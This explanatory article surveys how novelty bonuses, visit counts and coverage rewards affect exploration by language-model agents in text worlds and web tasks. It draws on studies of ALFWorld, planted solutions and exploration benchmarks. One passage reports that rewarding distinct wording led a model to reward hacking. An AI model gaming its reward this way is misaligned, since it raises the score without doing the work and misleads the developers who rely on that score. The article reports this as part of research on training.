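# Novelty bonuses and visit counts for exploration by language-model agents

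## How language-model agents act, and what a novelty bonus adds

A language-model agent is a language model that works step by step in an environment, such as a website, a program or a simulated house. At each step it reads an observation, such as a web page or a line of text, and writes an action. The environment carries out the action and returns a new observation, and this continues until the agent succeeds or runs out of steps. Developers often train such an agent by letting it attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. A novelty bonus is an extra reward, given only during training, for reaching something the agent has rarely or never encountered. The argument for the bonus is that agents commonly repeat themselves, and an agent that keeps doing so rarely succeeds, so it rarely receives the ordinary reward.

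### One episode in a simulated house

Much of the research uses *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a text game of household chores. It has 3,553 training tasks of six types, most of which involve finding an object, sometimes washing, heating or cooling it, and putting it somewhere. The game's replies come from templates, and an action that fails or changes nothing always gets the reply "Nothing happens."

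In an example game from *State-OPD* (2026), a paper on training one agent from another, the first observation lists two beds, a desk, three drawers, a garbage can, a laundry hamper and a shelf, and gives the task of putting two CDs in a drawer. The CDs come into view only when the agent goes to the desk. The agent therefore sees only the part of the state (the condition the environment is in) that it has walked up to.

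An episode is one attempt at a task, from the starting state until success or the step limit. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a successful episode in which the task was to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. The agent went to the sink and found it empty, then went to the countertop, saw a mug and took it. It walked to the fridge, spent two steps cooling the mug, went to the coffee machine and put the mug in. The episode took eight steps, and the full record of its observations and actions is called the trajectory.

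A second agent played the same game. It was trained the same way, but without the first agent's small penalty for every observation already seen in the episode. Its first three steps were the same. Then it took the mug back to the sink and kept issuing a command to go where it already was. Of its 50 steps, 31 returned "Nothing happens.", and it never cooled the mug. One game, picked as an illustration, proves little about the penalty, but it is a fair example of the failure, in which the agent uses up its steps without breaking anything or going anywhere absurd.

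Shridhar and colleagues had already noticed such loops with their own, much smaller agent. The reply to a failed action contains no useful feedback, so an agent that always picks its most likely action will tend to pick the same wrong one again. A modern language model usually has its recent steps in the prompt, so its input changes with each step and this explanation no longer fits exactly, but the loops still happen. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) reproduces a trajectory in which an agent that needed a pencil examined the same desk several times in a row, even though the pencil was in the reply each time.

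### Why a reward at the end can teach so little

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action, given what it has read. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to make actions more likely if they turned out better than some baseline and less likely if they turned out worse. The advantage is the difference between how an action turned out and the baseline, and methods differ mostly in where they get the baseline.

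Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO uses a second learned function, the value function, to estimate the advantage. The value function predicts how much reward is still to come, and the advantage measures how much better the outcome was than that prediction. PPO also clips each update, so once an action's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, say 20%, in the favoured direction, moving it further does not improve the training objective.

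For a large language model the value function is typically another model of about the same size, which costs memory and computation. It is also hard to train well when the only reward arrives at the very end. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, therefore dropped it. Their method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same problem and uses the group's own average as the baseline. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

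$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and, when the reward depends only on the outcome, everything the model wrote in that attempt gets the same advantage.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the mug task, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If one succeeds, the average is 0.125, the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +2.6, and each failure gets about −0.4. The update makes the successful attempt's actions more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every numerator is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven update, however close one of the attempts came. For this reason, the training recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. PPO has a similar problem. If no attempt ever earns a reward, the value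 function learns to predict zero, and no attempt's reward exceeds that prediction.

This is common at the start of training. Dupty and colleagues report that an untrained model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeds on 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks, and on 0% of those that involve two objects. If every task had a 4.1% chance of success, about 72% of groups of eight would fail entirely. The true share would be higher because the successes are concentrated on the easier tasks.

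There is some evidence that training can make a model explore less on the tasks it hasn't solved. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, trained models on mathematics problems and tracked how many different answers they gave. As the models settled on right answers to the problems they could solve, their answers to the unsolved problems also became less varied, even though those problems provided no learning signal. The study tested only mathematics, but if the same thing happens to agents, training on easy tasks narrows the search on hard ones.

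Environments differ in how late the reward comes. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written instructions. The agent types searches and clicks through pages of results, items and item details. It receives a reward, between 0 and 1, only when it buys something, and the amount depends on how well the product's type, attributes, options and price match the instruction.

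*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) is a text world of ten connected locations where an agent carries out 30 elementary-school science tasks, such as wiring up a metal fork to test whether it conducts electricity. The agent's score rises as it meets subgoals, so it can score points even when it fails the task.

Someone has to write those subgoals for each task, but a novelty bonus gives failed attempts different scores without them. The attempt that got the mug as far as the fridge earns a larger bonus than the one that stood at the sink, so the two no longer tie. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can then magnify a very small difference.

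### The classical count bonus

The best-understood novelty bonus needs only a table. Write $N(s)$ for the visit count of a state $s$, the number of times the agent has reached it. On each visit the agent receives, on top of any task reward,

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant that sets the scale. With $\beta = 1$ the first visit pays 1, the fourth pays 0.5 and the hundredth pays 0.1. The form goes back to Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, who counted pairs of a state and an action. The general idea is older. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) traces it to Dyna-Q+, an algorithm of 1990 that paid according to how long ago the agent had last visited a state.

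The bonus uses a square root because the error in an average of $N$ noisy measurements shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Sasikumar and colleagues, 2017) cites bounds of this kind to justify the bonus. The bonus is therefore about as large as the amount by which the agent may be underestimating the state's value.

Suppose the agent goes wherever its estimate plus this margin is highest. If the place is as good as that total, the agent was right to go. If it is worse, each visit shrinks the margin until the agent stops making that mistake. Researchers call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. In a paper on an algorithm called V-MAX, Rao and Whiteson write that several such algorithms are guaranteed to act near-optimally, with high probability, on all but a polynomial number of samples. They add that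 Strehl and Littman's family of methods needs careful tuning.

"Polynomial" can still be a lot. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* gives the bound for the 2008 algorithm, up to logarithmic factors, as

$$\frac{|S|^2\,|A|}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^6}$$

steps, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall one is willing to accept, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count. Twice as many states means four times the bound. In a maze of a few dozen rooms the method works well in practice. In a large environment the agent never sees most states at all, and the table gives every unvisited state the same count and so the same bonus, which is no guide to where to go next. Environments made of text have far too many possible states for a plain table.

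A second difficulty, which matters more for language models, is that methods like PPO and GRPO learn only from rewards the agent has already collected. The older algorithms planned before every action, so a bonus on something untried could pull the agent towards it. Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) point out in *#Exploration* that, with their own count bonus, the agent has to reach an unseen state before it can be rewarded for doing so, and at the beginning it has to get there by unguided exploration. A language model has an advantage over most learners because it already has some idea of where people keep mugs, but a bonus still cannot reinforce a move that the model never makes.

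Counting is one way to compute an intrinsic reward, which is any reward that comes from the agent's own experience rather than from success at the task. Researchers long studied the two separately. Work on counting had proofs for problems small enough to list every state in a table, while work on intrinsic reward had looser ideas about curiosity. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) formally connected them.

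### Counting in text games, 2018

In *Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games*, Yuan, Côté and colleagues (2018) tested visit counts on agents that read and write text. The agents were small neural networks that learned their vocabulary from scratch, not language models in today's sense, and they wrote two-word commands such as "go north". They had to find a coin at the far end of a chain of rooms. The chain had no side rooms in the easy version, while in the hard version every room on the path had two dead ends attached. A game's level was the number of steps on the shortest route.

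The study compared a lifetime count with an episodic count. The lifetime count ("cumulative" in the paper) runs over all of training, and it gave a bonus of $\beta\, n^{-1/3}$ for an observation seen $n$ times, which declines more slowly than $n^{-1/2}$. The episodic count resets to zero at the start of each episode, and it gave a bonus of $\beta$ only the first time an observation appeared in that episode. With $\beta = 1$, as in the study, the bonus for a room that the agent has entered a thousand times is 0.1 under the lifetime count, but still 1 under the episodic count on the first visit in each episode.

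Both schemes counted observations alone, not pairs of an observation and a command, because most commands in a text game do nothing. An agent given a bonus for each new pair would collect it by trying every invalid command in every room.

Without a bonus, the networks failed to learn even simple games. The lifetime bonus helped somewhat, but less as the games got harder, while the episodic bonus kept helping. The gap between the two bonuses also grew when an agent had to learn many games at once.

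The researchers also tested the agents on games they had never played, with the counting switched off and no further learning. After training on 500 easy games of level 10, the agents with the episodic bonus solved unseen easy games of level 30 almost perfectly. On hard games they overfitted, getting better at the training games but worse at new ones, so the researchers used a separate set of ten games to pick the best version of each agent. One of those agents then came close to perfect on the unseen hard games.

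Yuan and colleagues had hoped that the episodic bonus would teach an agent to use its memory to keep track of where it had been. They ran every test both on networks with a recurrent memory and on networks that received only the current text and the previous command. But the near-perfect agent had no recurrent memory. They found that, apart from backing out of dead ends, it always tried the exits in anticlockwise order. In a map without loops, that rule reaches every room and needs no memory beyond the last command.

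So the agents kept searching the way the bonus had taught them, even after it was gone. It is unclear whether this amounts to a taste for novelty, since they still had a coin to find and the search helped them find it. Yuan and colleagues say the search rule would fail on maps with loops. Counting was also unusually easy in these games because, as they note in a later version of the paper, the same state always produced exactly the same text.

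### New observations and new wording

All the bonuses so far reward the agent for what the environment shows it. Much work on language models uses the same exploration vocabulary, and often the same square root, for variety in what the model writes instead.

The entropy bonus, an optional term in PPO, rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many actions. An agent with this bonus might choose evenly among ten invalid commands at the sink and get "Nothing happens." every time, so varying its output would not vary what it observes. Conversely, an agent that opens one cupboard after another sees something new at every step, even though its commands are almost identical.

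Song and colleagues counted final answers, giving answer $a$ to question $x$ a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N(x,a)}$, capped at 1, where $N(x,a)$ is the number of times the model has given that answer over training. Counting works because mathematics questions have few distinct answers, under 50 per question on average in their samples. The plain form of the bonus consistently improved results on training problems, but only sometimes on test problems. They suspect that the model returned too often to answers it had already found to be wrong.

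*Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts visits within a single piece of reasoning, treating each short run of consecutive tokens as a state. Its counts are episodic, while Song and colleagues use lifetime counts, but both methods count over the model's own text. Counting over text is reasonable for a model that answers a mathematics question in one go, because it has no environment to observe and can explore only in its text.

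An agent can produce new wording without doing anything new, and because the model controls its own wording, it matters which of the two the bonus rewards. Wang and colleagues report that directly rewarding the number of distinct token sequences led to reward hacking, in which the model raises the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. They instead rewarded length and penalized redundancy. To prevent a similar problem, Song and colleagues kept the final answer out of the update so that the model could not simply learn to print unusual answers.

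Observations are harder to fake than actions. Dupty and colleagues argue that an agent can avoid a penalty on repeated observations only by reaching a different state, because it controls its actions but not the text that comes back. This is roughly true in ALFWorld, where observations follow fixed templates, but less true on a website with a search box, where a nonsense query can also bring up a page the agent has never seen.

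## Checking whether too little exploration is the problem

A novelty bonus can help an agent that fails because it never found what it needed, but it is much less likely to help one that found it and did not use it. The success rate alone does not distinguish these two kinds of failure.

The agent that got stuck with the mug is hard to classify. It was holding the mug, and ALFWorld's opening text lists the furniture in the room, so it had presumably read that there was a fridge. Its wasted steps could count as too little exploration, since it stopped going anywhere new, or as a failure to act on what it knew. A developer who responds with a novelty bonus is assuming that the problem is too little exploration.

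### Splitting the missing reward in two

Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, turned the distinction into arithmetic. Let $R^*$ be the highest total reward possible in an episode and $R$ the total the agent actually collects. Between them comes $R^{\sigma}$, the total that a perfect planner would collect if it knew only what the agent has discovered so far. Then

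$$R^* - R = (R^* - R^{\sigma}) + (R^{\sigma} - R)$$

The first bracket is the exploration gap, the reward that nobody could have collected with the agent's knowledge. The second is the exploitation gap, the reward that the agent knew enough to collect but didn't.

In one worked example, the best possible total is 15. The agent first collects 9, the most its knowledge allows, so the exploration gap accounts for all 6 missing points. In the next episode it tries an unfamiliar path and collects only 3, but a perfect planner with its new knowledge could collect 12. Someone watching only the reward would conclude that the agent was getting worse, because the total shortfall has doubled to 12, but the exploration gap has halved to 3.

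Grams and colleagues applied this to models from 2024, which they told to explore grids of rooms containing balls of different values. GPT-4o ended with an exploration gap of 0.30 of the maximum reward, hardly better than the 0.32 of an agent that moved at random, while OpenAI's o1-mini ended with 0.06. In one of the smaller grids, o1-mini and Llama 3.3 collected similar amounts of reward even though their exploration gaps differed significantly. These models are long out of date, but it is still true that agents with similar rewards can differ in how well they explore.

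The method has two limits. The agents had instructions to explore, so part of their exploitation gap was reward they gave up on purpose. The method also needs the perfect planner, which is possible in a small grid but not on a real website.

Less direct evidence is mixed. *Failing to Explore* (2026) gave models a fixed number of queries for tasks such as finding the highest point of a hidden landscape. Simple programs that explored first and then exploited beat the models on every task at every budget. One small model plainly explored too little. It typically settled on a local peak early and spent most of its remaining queries nearby.

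*Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* found that leading models gathered information with close to optimal efficiency in a simple setting. In a harder one, where the agent had to combine what it learned over many trials, recent models struggled to improve until the researchers prompted them to summarize their observations at regular intervals. The summaries added no new observations, so the models must already have had the information.

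Even without a perfect planner, a developer can test separately whether an agent explores enough and whether it uses what it finds. One test measures how much of the environment the agent discovers when it explores freely. Another places the answer where the agent will encounter it and records whether the agent uses it.

### Measuring what an agent finds

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured the first half with what they call Exploration Checkpoint Coverage, or checkpoint coverage for short. For each environment they prepare a list of $M$ checkpoints $c_1, \dots, c_M$, which are things that a competent explorer should discover. The coverage of a trajectory $\tau$ is the share of the list that it contains:

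$$\mathrm{ECC}(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[c_i \in \tau]$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the agent found the checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that finds 10 of 40 checkpoints scores 0.25.

A script builds the list from the game engine's internal record of the environment. It collects locations, objects and affordances (actions that work on a particular thing, such as opening a drawer), then drops duplicates and irrelevant entries. A location counts as found when the agent receives its description, and an object when it appears in the reply to an interaction or examination. An affordance counts only once the agent has successfully carried out the action. Scoring uses text matching, so it doesn't need a model as a judge.

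Unlike a visit count, coverage has a maximum, and an agent cannot raise it with junk such as the page returned by a nonsense search query, because that page will not be on the list. However, somebody with access to the engine has to prepare the list in advance, which is easy for a simulated house and usually impossible for a live website.

Ye and colleagues then gave various models up to 100 steps in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextCraft, a game in which the agent gathers materials and crafts items from recipes it has to discover. They gave the models no task and prompted them to explore systematically, trust observations over assumptions, and stop when they judged that they had explored enough.

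The researchers also tested whether the exploration was useful. Each explorer summarized what it had learned, and the researchers put the summary into the prompt of a second agent, which then attempted tasks. The second agent was always an untrained Qwen3-4B (an open model with 4 billion parameters). The last column below is the change in the second agent's success rate, in percentage points.

| Explorer | ALFWorld coverage | ScienceWorld coverage | TextCraft coverage | Average coverage | Effect on the second agent |
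|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.3% | 32.1% | 15.2% | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task training | 11.2% | 15.4% | 11.3% | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.5% | 29.3% | 20.6% | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 32.8% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8% | 33.7% | 22.1% | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.3% | 38.7% | 57.6% | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.8% | 89.3% | 82.5% | 89.5% | +8.6 |

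Task training, which is GRPO with a reward only for success, cut Qwen3-4B's average coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5% with no special training, so too little exploration in this test is more a problem of small models than of language models in general.

Some of the drop in coverage after task training comes from agents that stopped early. In one bedroom, a task-trained model read the opening description, declared itself done and wrote a summary of generic guesses. A model trained only on tasks may fail to explore without one, which is a different problem from searching poorly during a task. Early stopping doesn't explain the whole drop, because in ALFWorld the trained Qwen3-4B used more steps than the untrained one (about 36 versus 19) and still covered slightly less.

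The last column shows that exploration can do harm, since summaries from every small model made the second agent worse. Among these models, higher coverage did not predict less harm. Qwen3-4B covered more before task training than after, but its summaries also did more harm before training. In a separate ALFWorld test, Ye and colleagues varied the length of the exploration phase and found that a ten-step phase hurt the second agent, even when the explorer had been trained for coverage. They attribute this to noise, because a short exploration phase yields a partial and possibly misleading summary.

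*Toward Autonomous UI Exploration* (Nica, Shanbhogue et al., 2025) reports a measure similar to checkpoint coverage for a real web application, the code-hosting site GitLab. The measure is the number of distinct functions an agent uncovered in a private copy of the site, divided by the average number that three people found in an hour. On a copy full of projects, clicking page elements at random for 2,000 steps reached 44% of the human average. On a freshly installed copy, where most functions appear only after someone has created an account and a project, random clicking reached 3.7%. An agent built from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which chose its next goal partly by predicted novelty, reached 76% on the fresh copy.

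The two copies of GitLab need different remedies. In the copy where new pages are one click away, almost any variation in behaviour will find them, and a bonus can then reinforce that behaviour. In the other, the new pages are behind a registration form, so an agent has to complete several correct steps before it sees anything a bonus would reward.

### Paying for coverage in training

Ye and colleagues next used coverage as a reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO, in groups of eight attempts, on a mix of task and exploration attempts. In task attempts, the agent had a goal and earned a reward for success. In exploration attempts, it had no goal, and its reward was its checkpoint coverage. The standard mix was five task attempts to each exploration attempt. For comparison, they trained other copies on tasks alone and on exploration alone.

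They tested every model in two ways. In direct execution, the agent starts the task at once. In Explore-then-Act, it first explores without knowing the task, writes a summary, and then attempts the task with the summary in its prompt. The success rates below are averages over the three environments.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, direct | Qwen2.5-7B, exploring first | Qwen3-4B, direct | Qwen3-4B, exploring first |
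|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 24.2% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 68.4% | 67.4% | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 39.0% | 43.1% | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Mixed | 70.9% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploration training alone roughly doubled Qwen3-4B's success rate, even though the agent received no reward for completing tasks. Presumably it learned how the environments work, such as which commands they accept and what it has to open before looking inside. But its success rate was still far below what task training achieved.

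Mixed training beat task training by about 3 points in direct execution, and by about 6 when both agents explored first. These gains are modest and uneven. For Qwen3-4B in direct execution, mixing added 5.9 points in ALFWorld, 3.7 in TextCraft and 0.3 in ScienceWorld. The mixed agents made fewer task attempts, though, because exploration took up a sixth of their training. Exploring first takes extra steps in the environment, which the success rate does not reflect.

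The ratio of task attempts to exploration attempts matters a good deal. With Qwen3-4B in ALFWorld, direct success was 84.6% with task attempts alone and fell to 79.5% with five exploration attempts to each task attempt. It was 86.1% with three task attempts to each exploration attempt, 90.5% with five, and 87.9% with ten. The five-to-one ratio was chosen because it did best in ALFWorld, so the ALFWorld gain in particular may be slightly overstated.

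The transcripts suggest why mixing helped even agents that had no exploration phase. In failed direct attempts, task-only agents repeated actions at a rate of 63.4% and recovered from errors in 0% of cases, compared with 24.9% and 20.1% for agents with exploration training. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the two kinds of agent failed at different tasks, but the differences are large.

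Ye and colleagues also changed the ALFWorld test houses by moving objects, changing what an agent must do before using something, and adding distracting lookalikes. The task-only agent performed much worse after these changes, while the mixed agent that explored first declined the least. This is the best case for exploration, because memorizing where mugs usually are doesn't help an agent when someone has moved them.

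These results are good evidence that rewarding discovery can help small models in text worlds, but weaker evidence that a novelty bonus would. The reward here was based on a prepared list and given in separate attempts that had no task, whereas a novelty bonus is normally added to the task reward and calculated from the agent's own record of what it has seen. The prompt also asked for exploration, so high coverage isn't evidence that the agent would seek novelty without being asked.

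One of the study's examples shows how hard it can be to tell whether too little exploration caused a failure. The task was again to cool a mug and put it on the coffee machine. An agent that had explored the kitchen finished in seven steps. A task-only agent, whose exploration had covered nothing, searched for dozens of steps before finding the mug, then spent its last five steps trying to cool it with a fridge it was not standing next to. Ye and colleagues present this as a result of poor exploration, which does fit the aimless search. It fits the last five steps less well, because by then the agent had found both the mug and the fridge, which it had visited on its second step.

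### Planting the answer where the agent will see it

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested the second half of the diagnosis in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*. They put a complete solution to each task into the agent's environment and recorded whether the agent came across the solution and whether the agent did anything with it.

The researchers used three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench has varied tasks on a Linux command line, and SWE-Bench Verified has real bug reports that the agent must resolve by editing code. In both, the solution was in a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, the agent does everyday digital chores, such as managing email and calendars, through the command-line interfaces of simulated apps. For this benchmark, the researchers added a command to the help page and explained there that it "returns the complete solution to this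 task".

An agent discovers the solution if one of its commands brings the file name or the help entry into its context. It interacts with the solution if any of its commands refers to it, for instance by opening or running the file. The agents made $n = 10$ attempts at each task. If $c$ of them interacted with the solution, the estimated chance of at least one interaction in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

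averaged over tasks, and discovery has the same formula. For an agent that opened the file in three of its ten attempts, this gives 30% for a single attempt and 92% for five.

Command A is a Cohere model that the researchers had fine-tuned on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench. The single-attempt rates for three models were as follows.

| Benchmark | Model | Discovered the solution | Interacted with it |
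|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command A | 79.7% | 50.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Command A | 93.9% | 14.8% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100.0% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | Command A | 90.8% | 6.3% |

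The agents usually saw the planted solutions but usually didn't use them. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, planting them raised the success rate from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 45.9% to 46.9% on SWE-Bench and from 40.5% to 43.1% on AppWorld.

An agent might leave a solution it discovers untouched because it thinks using an answer key is wrong or suspects a trap, rather than because it explores too little. Engländer and colleagues tested this by having GLM-4.7 review what agents wrote in the three turns after each discovery, in attempts where they never touched the solution. GLM-4.7 found no agent that expressed suspicion, and agents stated a preference for their own approach in at most 4.9% of these attempts. In the rest, they mostly either did not mention the solution (50% of the time for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, over 96% for both models on SWE-Bench)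 or mentioned it and moved on. These results mostly rule out the alternative explanations, although a model could have learned to avoid such files without writing down a reason.

The file's name made little difference. On SWE-Bench, the interaction rate was 7.0% when the file was called "SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md", compared with 8.4% for a plain name.

The agents were also able to use what they found. With an explicit instruction in the Terminal-Bench prompt to find and run the file, gpt-oss-120b did so in 95% of attempts, and its success rate rose to 81.7%. A milder intervention was a message, sent at the moment of discovery, asking the agent to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant. This raised interaction from 37.1% to 53.3%.

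### What changes how often agents use what they find

Engländer and colleagues varied four things, starting with the agent's tools. On SWE-Bench, they compared agents that had only a command line with agents that also had a dedicated file-editing tool. Adding the editor cut gpt-oss-120b's interaction rate from 16.0% to 8.4% in one of the two agent programs they tried, and from 17.4% to 11.3% in the other. They conjecture that an agent with an editor goes straight to editing, while one without it has to look at files first.

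Removing the editor for this reason would be a mistake. In the first of those programs, gpt-oss-120b solved 50.8% of the ordinary SWE-Bench tasks with the editor and 5.8% without it. The researchers say that the configurations that make agents most curious also perform best on the unmodified benchmarks, which is true of their prompts but clearly not of their tools.

More reasoning helped on some benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution in 11% of attempts at its lowest reasoning setting, 28% at the middle one and 37% at the highest. The share of discoveries that led to an interaction also rose, from 18% to 46%, so finding the file more often does not fully explain the increase. On AppWorld, the interaction rate stayed near zero at every setting.

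The prompt also affected the interaction rate. On Terminal-Bench, the rate was 23.1% with a basic prompt, 29.3% when the prompt told the agent to begin by exploring its environment, and 37.1% when it told the agent to investigate every file it discovered. Success on the ordinary benchmark also rose, from 40.0% to 44.5%. The Terminal-Bench results in the table used the strictest prompt, so even when told to investigate every file, gpt-oss-120b did not interact with the solution in more than half of the attempts in which it saw it.

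Narrow fine-tuning made exploration worse. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Command A to imitate successful trajectories on either AppWorld tasks or broader Terminal-Bench-style tasks, then tested both on AppWorld with planted solutions. The AppWorld specialist succeeded more often with one attempt per task (44.2% against 34.5%), but slightly less often with ten (about 66% against 69%). Over ten attempts, it was also less likely to touch the planted solution at least once (26.9% against 41.5%). The specialist had apparently learned one good way of doing the tasks and kept to it. Ye and colleagues saw a similar effect after task training, but they used reinforcement learning instead of imitation.

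Changing the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more or less random, had almost no effect. Three attempts to fine-tune the habit directly also failed. In one, the researchers selected training examples with inquisitive first turns. In another, they removed files partway through an episode and restored them later. In the third, they inserted misleading turns that the agent had to recover from. None of these methods is a novelty bonus, and nobody seems to have run the planted-solution test on an agent trained with one.

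### Newer models

There appear to be no published results for checkpoint coverage or planted solutions on models newer than those above. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 measure discovery separately from use in more recent models, but their environments are puzzles about hidden rules, not households or websites.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *ExplorationBench*, built two small worlds with deliberately misleading manuals. One is a programming language with 31 altered or hidden rules. For example, it silently scrambles every whole number, so a command to print 100 prints 127. The other is a system of formal logic with 24 altered rules. A model experiments for four rounds to discover the rules, then solves 70 new problems without access to the world.

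Exploration clearly improved the models' scores. In the programming world, Claude Opus 5 went from 3.8% before exploring to 89.0% in the best of three runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from 11.0% to 88.1%. The researchers also gave the models the full list of true rules, without any exploration, to find out what was still limiting them. In the logic world, this raised every model to between 96% and 100%, compared with 60% to 81% in the best runs by exploration, so the models there had lacked information. In the programming world, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 69.5% with the list alone, less than it had by exploring, because the experiments had also given it practice. Even when models there could correctly state every rule a problem required, they solved it only 73.4% of the time.

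The same models had different problems in different environments, so a diagnosis from one environment may not apply to another. In the programming world, every run used nearly its full allowance of experiments, yet two runs of the same model could finish as much as 73 points apart, so more activity was not the solution either.

Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in *AdaExploreBench*. The agent has to choose among four actions in cases from areas such as finance and healthcare. A hidden rule determines the correct action and changes without notice. The agent may pause to try out as many cases of its own design as it likes. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones score 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67 and GPT-6 Sol 62.

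Wang and colleagues tested two variations that bear directly on this diagnosis. When they left the finished cases in the agent's view, so that evidence accumulated without any effort by the agent, scores rose by 9.4 points on average. When they instead forced the agents to run a minimum number of trials, the average number of distinct trials rose from 34 to 54 (counting a trial repeated after the rule had changed as distinct), but scores fell by 2 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents ran enough trials but chose uninformative ones, though the study did not measure trial quality directly.

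### Which failures a bonus can address

The forced trials weaken the simplest argument for a bonus. Some of the extra trials were repeats made after the rule had changed, but many were probably new, and a bonus for new trials would have rewarded those. The scores still did not improve. Training might work better than forcing trials, since it could in principle teach an agent which trials lead to success. But the agent would learn this from the task reward, and the bonus would only provide more varied attempts to learn from.

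A bonus is most likely to help agents that loop, stop early or search only familiar places. Coverage training reduced these failures, and a small penalty for repeated observations also removes many of the loops. A developer can recognize such cases by reading failed transcripts, or by putting the missing information into the prompt. If the success rate then rises sharply, as it did in the logic world, the agent lacked information. Even so, a bonus can help only if the agent sometimes reaches the information by itself, which random clicking in the empty copy of GitLab almost never did.

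A novelty bonus does little to help an agent that has already read the relevant text but carries on as before, because the agent receives the bonus when the observation arrives, whatever it does next. It is easier to try a prompt that asks the agent to reflect, a regular summary or a higher reasoning level, and each of these has worked in at least one setting.

The planted solutions fall somewhere in between. An agent that lists a directory has seen the solution's name but not its contents, so opening the file would earn the bonus for a new observation. A bonus might therefore make agents open more files, including the one with the solution, but it wouldn't favor that file over other unopened files. In AppWorld, an agent would earn as much for reading the phone app's help page as for calling the command that returns the solution.

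## Deciding what counts as a new state

A novelty bonus needs a rule for deciding whether the agent has visited a state before. Comparing text is enough in the coin-hunting games of 2018 and in ALFWorld, but it fails immediately on a website.

An agent learning to use an online shop might visit the home page three times. The page has a clock, an advertisement that changes on every load, and a basket icon that shows the number of items inside. The basket is empty on the first two visits, and only the clock and the advertisement change between them. The agent then puts a kettle in the basket, so the icon shows a 1 on the third visit. A good rule would treat the second visit as a repeat and the third as new, because an agent with something in its basket can go on to pay.

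A table that counts the raw text of the page ends up with three entries, each with a count of one. With $\beta = 1$, every visit earns the full bonus of 1, and so would each of a thousand reloads. An agent that opened a different department at every step would earn no more than one that kept reloading. Under GRPO, attempts of equal length would all earn the same total bonus, which would cancel out. Longer attempts would earn more than shorter ones, so the bonus would teach the agent to take more steps.

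A rule can split one state into many, as it does here, and reward the agent when it has found nothing new. It can also merge different states into one and give no bonus for a real discovery. Reducing one error usually increases the other.

### Exact matching and removing what changes

Exact matching requires very little computation. A program computes a short fingerprint of the page, called a hash, and looks it up in a table, which takes about as long with a million stored pages as with ten. *Locality-Sensitive Hashing for Efficient Web Application Security Testing* (2020) describes earlier tools that worked this way as too strict for nearly identical pages. Such pages are common. *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection* (2021) cites research that put the share of near-duplicates on the web at 30%, and a five-week study of 55,000 addresses in which two-thirds of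 the pages changed, mostly in minor ways.

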